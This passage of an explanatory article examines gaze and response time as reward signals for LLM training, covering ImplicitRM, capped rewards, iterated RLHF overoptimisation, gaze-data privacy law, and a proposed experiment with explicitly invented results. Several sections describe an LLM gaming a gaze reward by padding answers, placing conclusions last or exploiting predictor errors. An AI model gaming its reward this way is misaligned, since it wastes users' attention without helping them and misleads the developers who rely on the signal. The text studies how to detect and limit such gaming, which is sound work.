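Even the estimates of 0.25 and 0.5 seconds are hard to get right. If good answers tend to be longer and people linger over good content, an ordinary regression attributes some of that lingering to length, and the correction then subtracts it. Corrections for watch time have the same weakness. A developer could get a cleaner estimate by having editors write the same content at two lengths and randomly assigning each reader one version.

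### Randomising the position

Randomly placing answers on the left or right, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did with images, works even if nobody knows that the tracker favours one side, which is a big advantage over subtracting an estimate of the bias. But if an error adds 2 seconds to whichever answer is on the left, each comparison is still off by 2 seconds, so the developer needs many comparisons for the errors to average out.

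Randomising only helps with things that the developer controls. If the LLM can use bold type or add a red triangle, these are part of the answer and stay with it wherever it appears on the screen. The developer can show all answers in the same plain format while recording gaze, but this removes some formatting that readers would have found useful.

### What ImplicitRM corrects

Wang and colleagues propose a method called ImplicitRM to account for users who like an answer but don't copy it. One network estimates the probability that a user likes the answer, and another estimates the probability that the user is inclined to copy. The software uses both estimates to calculate the probability that an uncopied answer was good.

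Suppose the estimated probability of liking an answer is 60 per cent. In a factual conversation where people copy 90 per cent of the answers they like, the probability that an uncopied answer was liked is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.9} = 0.13$$

In a casual chat where users copy only 10 per cent of the answers they like, the probability that they liked an uncopied answer is 0.57. Training then counts the uncopied answer as 13 or 57 per cent liked, depending on the setting, instead of as disliked. The two networks keep adjusting as these percentages change.

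Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets by comparing predicted preferences with the ratings in each dataset, which in UltraFeedback come from an AI model instead of people. The figures are R², the share of the variation in the ratings that each method explained:

| Dataset | Treating uncopied answers as disliked | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
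| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating silence as dislike, and several older methods don't treat it that way either. None of these datasets contains records of anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues took explicit ratings and simulated which of the liked answers a user would copy. They name clicks, copies and skips as examples of implicit feedback, but tested only this simulated signal, not gaze.

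The method is provably unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but data on what users copy can't guarantee that on its own. If users copy 40 per cent of a certain kind of answer, they might like 80 per cent and copy half of those, or like half and copy 80 per cent of those. The two networks have interchangeable roles in the training formulas, so both explanations fit the data equally well. A developer would need some stated ratings to tell which explanation is right.

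Gaze also lacks a clear positive signal. The method relies on users liking the answers they copy, so only the absence of a copy is ambiguous. A long look is ambiguous too, because it can mean that the user is confused.

### Letting people's choices set the direction

A more cautious design lets people state which answer is better and uses behaviour only to estimate how much better. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, do this with the time people take to choose. They assume a drift-diffusion model, in which people decide quickly when one option is clearly better. If Y is 1 when a person chooses the first option and −1 when they choose the second, and T is the decision time, the difference r between the options' scores is

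$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

Here 𝔼 stands for the average over many choices between the same two options, and the units of time are the model's own. The model predicts:

| Difference r | People who choose the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Choices alone hardly distinguish a difference of 2 from one of 3, since almost everyone picks the better option in both cases. But decision time falls by nearly a third when the difference rises from 2 to 3.

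Sawarni and colleagues designed their loss so that small errors in the estimated decision time have a much smaller effect on the scores. It did better than learning from choices alone in tests with synthetic and partly synthetic data, including an image task. The loss is harder to apply to text because the response time then includes reading, and long answers take longer to read however clear the choice is.

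Papadopoulos and colleagues propose a similar approach for gaze, treating frequent switching between two images as a sign of low confidence. Developers could give uncertain choices less weight, remove them, or send them to another person for review. Review is the safest of these while the predictions are only 66 per cent accurate, because a wrong prediction then creates extra work rather than losing a good label.

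Weighting can reverse the majority preference, even though it leaves each person's choice unchanged. Suppose 60 people choose a careful answer after comparing it closely with a flashy one, and 40 choose the flashy one at a glance. If the developer halves the weight of hesitant choices, the careful answer has a total weight of 30 and the flashy one 40. Setting a minimum weight limits this risk. With a minimum of 0.5, weighting can't reverse a majority above two thirds. With a minimum of 0.8, it can't reverse one above 56 per cent.

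Developers can also record gaze only on fixed material, as with the robots that learned from their operators' eye movements, so that training can't change where people look. This doesn't prevent gaming if the developer trains a gaze predictor on fixed texts and then rewards an LLM for high predictions, because the LLM can write whatever the predictor overrates.

### Limiting how far optimisation goes

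A capped reward stops growing once gaze reaches a certain level. For the question about descaling a kettle, people looked at the clear answer for 15 seconds, the convoluted one for 40 and the empty one for 1. With a cap of 15 seconds, the clear and convoluted answers tie and the empty one still scores lower, so another signal, such as stated preferences, can be used to choose between the first two. But a tax question needs a higher cap, and padding can still raise the reward for an answer below the cap.

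*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a smooth version of a cap. It compares each answer's score with the scores of reference answers and passes the differences through the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, which never exceeds 1. An answer that scores 3 points above a reference answer gets a reward of 0.95, and one that scores 6 points above gets 0.998. Doubling the lead adds less than 0.05, so there is little incentive to produce answers with extreme scores. But the reward still never falls as the score rises, so if the score ranks a worse answer above a better one, the cap doesn't correct the error.

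Early stopping ends training before the proxy and the target diverge. Karwowski (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that optimising an imperfect reward too far often lowered true performance across a wide range of simulated environments, and derived a stopping rule that provably avoids this. Any such guarantee has to assume something about how far the proxy can differ from the target, and nobody has measured that difference for gaze. A developer would have to keep checking quality by other means, because gaze time can keep rising after usefulness has peaked, as in the best-of-n example.

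Developers can also update the reward model with judgements of the newly optimised outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* over four rounds with a small LLM, using a seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In each round, the gold model compared new answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons and optimised the LLM against it.

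In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the LLM had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that distance. Keeping the data from all rounds and restarting from the original LLM each time worked best. When the researchers continued from the latest LLM, it did not recover from earlier overoptimisation. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimisation.

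These results don't carry over directly to gaze, because each round in Wolf and colleagues' experiment added new judgements from the target itself, while new gaze recordings would only add more proxy data. The recordings would correct a predictor that wrongly predicts people will read a repeated list of chemical names, since they would show people skipping it. But if the LLM has learned to put its conclusion last, the new recordings will confirm that people look at such answers for longer, and the updated predictor will keep rewarding them. Each round would need new quality ratings as well as new gaze recordings.

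### An experiment that would detect gaming

Researchers could detect gaming by training copies of one LLM on the same gaze reward, each more strongly than the last, and testing them all on new prompts. As in the work on overoptimisation, they could measure the strength of training by how far each copy has moved from the original, in nats. New readers would read answers from every version, in random order and the same layout, while a laboratory eye tracker recorded their gaze.

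The researchers would need several measures besides gaze:

- Other people rate the answers without knowing which version wrote them. They should not be the readers, because looking at an answer for longer may itself make people favour it.
- The readers answer comprehension questions after the text has disappeared. The researchers write these questions before training, based on what a good answer should explain, such as how much vinegar to use.
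- A week later, the readers say whether the answer solved their problem.

Invented results might look like this:

| Distance from the original (nats) | Predicted gaze | Recorded gaze | Blind rating (1–10) | Comprehension | Satisfied a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 s | 15 s | 6.5 | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 18 s | 17 s | 6.9 | 75% | 65% |
| 8 | 25 s | 22 s | 6.9 | 74% | 64% |
| 30 | 60 s | 24 s | 5.8 | 61% | 47% |

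The gaze reward helps up to 2 nats. Between 2 and 8 nats, people look 5 seconds longer without benefiting, which is gaming. By 30 nats, predicted gaze has more than doubled again but recorded gaze has barely changed, so the LLM is mostly exploiting the predictor's errors. The answers have also become worse.

To claim that ratings have stalled, the researchers need enough of them to notice an improvement. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, with 80 per cent probability and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, takes about

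$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} = 392$$

independent ratings of each version. Several ratings from one person are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

Ratings could also stall because the answers have no room left to improve. Training another copy of the LLM on stated preferences would help to rule this out if that copy's ratings kept rising. Training a further copy on gaze values shuffled among the answers would show how much of any decline comes from the training procedure rather than gaze.

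Average scores may not reveal the problem at first. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of scores, since training pushes LLMs towards the highest-scoring answers, where errors do the most damage. Researchers could similarly check whether the answers people look at longest are still good. They could then edit those answers, for example by moving the conclusion to the top. If the ratings stay the same and gaze time drops, the feature they edited is how the LLM was earning its reward.

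### Who can get at gaze data

Gaze can reveal things that a person never chose to share. Apple's privacy overview for the Vision Pro headset gives the examples of links someone almost clicked and apps they thought about downloading. People with dyslexia and people reading in a second language also tend to move their eyes differently. One short recording is weak evidence about anyone, but the personal baselines that make gaze rewards fairer require a company to keep recordings, or summaries of them, for every user.

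Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that companies could infer people's preferences from their gaze without their knowledge and use those preferences to manipulate them. They call for explicit consent and clear disclosure. Consent to eye tracking that sharpens a headset's picture does not cover using the same data to train a chatbot.

Headset makers differ in what gaze data they share with apps. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), the Vision Pro doesn't share eye input with apps, websites or Apple. The headset's newer software, visionOS 27, makes an exception for streaming, so that a computer can send full detail only for the part of the picture near where the user is looking. In *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explained that streaming extensions that pass a review get approximate gaze data, may use it only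 for streaming, and need the user's permission for every session. The games and other apps that use the stream don't get the gaze data.

In another thread, *Foveated Streaming with CloudXR using KRVR's native PCVR streaming app*, a developer asked for gaze summaries, such as how long people look at a region. The reply was that Apple deliberately allows eye input only for streaming. An ordinary Vision Pro app therefore can't measure how long people look at something, so its developer can't train on that data.

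Tech Policy Press' *Where you look is personal* notes that this is not the industry standard, and that companies are interested in using eye tracking to monitor attention and for advertising. Meta leaves eye tracking off by default on the Quest Pro. If the user agrees, apps can receive estimates of where the user is looking, but not the images of the eyes, which the headset deletes after processing. Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025) says Meta may process the gaze estimates on its own servers. Google's Android XR offers apps two levels of precision. *XR ANDROID eye tracking* describes the coarse level as suitable for basic avatars, and *Understand permissions for XR* classes both levels as "dangerous" permissions, so an app has to ask the user for them while it is running.

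These rules don't cover webcams. A website that runs a tracker such as WebGazer needs permission to use the camera, but the browser's request doesn't mention gaze.

The law mostly covers gaze through general rules on personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a gaze recording that a company can link to a person is personal data, so the company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use it. Stricter rules apply to health data, which could include a guess that someone has dyslexia, and to biometric data that a company uses to identify people. Users can withdraw their consent, but it is less clear what should happen to a model already trained on their recordings.

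The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of the iris, retina or facial geometry. It doesn't list gaze coordinates, though it might still cover a webcam tracker that maps the user's face. The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, and its preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion. A company might therefore break the AI Act by using eye movements to estimate how satisfied its paid annotators were with an answer, but not by asking them.
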